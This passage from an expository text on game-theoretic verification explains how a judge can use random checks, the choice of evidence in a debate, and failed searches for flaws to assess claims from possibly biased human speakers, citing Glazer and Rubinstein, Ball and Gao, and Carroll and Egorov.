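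Letting the speaker choose which fact the judge checks works badly when neither fact means much by itself. Suppose two witnesses each give one of ten possible times for a crime, all combinations are equally likely, and a lawyer claims that they disagree. The court can question only one witness. It should ask the lawyer what both will say, then question one of them at random. If the witnesses disagree, the lawyer can tell the truth and always pass. If they agree, he has to misreport one of them, and the court catches him half the time. The court is wrong in 5% of cases, compared with 10% if it always believed the lawyer and at least 9% under any rule that doesn't use chance.

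Glazer and Rubinstein also found that when a claim depends on two facts, one of two simple policies is wrong no more than a third of the time, whatever the share of true claims. If the judge rejects every claim, he is wrong only about the true ones. If he checks one of the two facts at random, he accepts all the true claims and at most half of the false ones. Rejecting everything is sure to be at least as good as random checking only when few claims are true.

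Being able to check one fact can also make a biased speaker's advice useful. A seller who always wants a sale can't influence a yes-or-no decision just by talking, as the section on speakers' interests explained. But *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) shows that he can influence it if the buyer can inspect part of the product.

Suppose a car has an engine, brakes and a gearbox, each equally likely to be good or bad. The car is worth £1,000 for each good part and costs £1,200. A buyer who tests one part at random should buy the car if that part is good, so the chance of a sale is 50% and his average gain is £400. If the seller instead says which part is best and the buyer tests that one, the chance of a sale rises to 88% and the buyer's average gain to £450.

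The seller's advice changes what the buyer learns from the test. If a part picked at random passes, the buyer should expect two good parts in total, but if the recommended part passes, he should expect only about 1.7, because the seller would have recommended it even if the other two were bad. If the recommended part fails, he knows that all three are bad. At a price of £1,600, he would do better to ignore this recommendation and pick a part himself. The seller could still help by naming the best two parts and letting the buyer choose between them. Ball and Gao find that vaguer advice of this kind can work at higher prices.

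In some cases a judge can learn everything the speaker knows by checking one point at random. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, work out when this is possible. One check is not enough, for example, when the speaker gains more from convincing the judge of one good quality if the judge also believes in the others. In the experiments by Burdea and colleagues, outcomes differed significantly depending on whether the speaker or the judge chose which point to check.

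### What a reply reveals

The judge can also learn from the evidence that speakers choose to show. Glazer and Rubinstein (2000), in *Debates and Decisions*, consider a question that depends on five facts, each equally likely to support either side. The judge wants to side with whichever speaker has the majority. The speakers know all five facts and can't lie about them, but he has time to hear only two. There are 32 possible combinations, and the best rule for each kind of debate still gets some of them wrong:

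| What the judge hears | Fewest combinations he gets wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Two facts from one speaker | 4 |
| One fact from each, at the same time | 5 |
| One fact from the first speaker, then a reply | 3 |

The last kind does best because the reply reveals more than the fact it contains. Under one of the best rules, if the first speaker shows fact 1, the second wins only by replying with fact 2. If the second speaker replies with fact 3 instead, the judge can infer that fact 2 supports the first speaker, because the second would otherwise have used it. The first speaker therefore has two facts to his opponent's one, even though each has shown only one. He has the majority unless both remaining facts go against him, so the judge is right to side with him three times out of four. Buyers used similar reasoning when they treated a seller's silence as bad news.

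The order of two facts can therefore decide the debate. Under this rule, facts 1 and 3 are each a losing reply to the other, so whoever speaks first wins. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every best rule treats at least one pair of facts this way.

They also asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent had shown that it got worse in Bangkok. The students had equally good evidence of improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, but could use only one. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city was chosen by more than 21%. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of a second group of 62 students chose Brussels.

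Perhaps the students thought that education in nearby countries tends to change together. To avoid this problem, Glazer and Rubinstein asked another group which of two television channels was better. After an opponent cited a report about Tuesday's programmes, 69% of 58 students preferred to reply with Wednesday's report rather than Thursday's. Their paper, *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, suggests that listeners take a distant reply as an admission that the speaker had no closer one. The surveys fit this explanation, but they show only which replies students expected to persuade people, and nearby comparisons may just feel more natural.

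A real judge has to be careful with this inference. Suppose one dentist points to a dark patch on an X-ray, and a second replies that cold drinks don't hurt the patient. The second dentist may have no answer about the patch, or she may have chosen the only evidence the patient can check for himself.

### When a search finds nothing

A judge who has looked for a flaw in an argument, or paid someone else to look, may find none. As with an opponent who finds no mistake in a debate, how much this should reassure him depends on how likely the search was to succeed. If it would have exposed a flaw in an unsound argument with probability d, and never wrongly condemns a sound one, the likelihood ratio of finding nothing is:

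1 / (1 − d)

When Alexander couldn't see what was wrong with Velikovsky, d was close to zero, so he learned almost nothing from failing to find a flaw. A judge can also use the formula to work out how thorough a search he needs. If he starts at 50% and must be 90% sure before he acts, he needs a search that would have found a flaw about 89% of the time if there was one.

More searches help only if they could find flaws that earlier searches missed. Suppose a judge starts out 50% confident that there is no flaw, and a single search finds half of all flaws. If each search has an independent 50% chance of finding any given flaw, ten searches that find nothing should make him 99.9% confident. But if half of all flaws are obvious and nobody he asks can find the rest, he should be 67% confident after the first search finds nothing and still 67% confident after the tenth.

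The judge could estimate d by giving a reviewer arguments in which another expert has planted mistakes, and counting how many the reviewer finds. A reviewer who finds 18 out of 20 is probably worth listening to. But this test may overestimate the chance of catching a deceiver, who will look for mistakes that are harder to find than the planted ones.

The reviewer also has to be willing to report what he finds. Suppose a dentist's business partner would notice 80% of her unnecessary fillings but mention only half of those he noticed. A patient with an unnecessary filling would then have a 40% chance of hearing about it. If a patient was 50% sure at first that his filling was necessary, the partner's silence should make him about 63% sure. Silence from an equally skilled dentist who always spoke up should make him about 83% sure.
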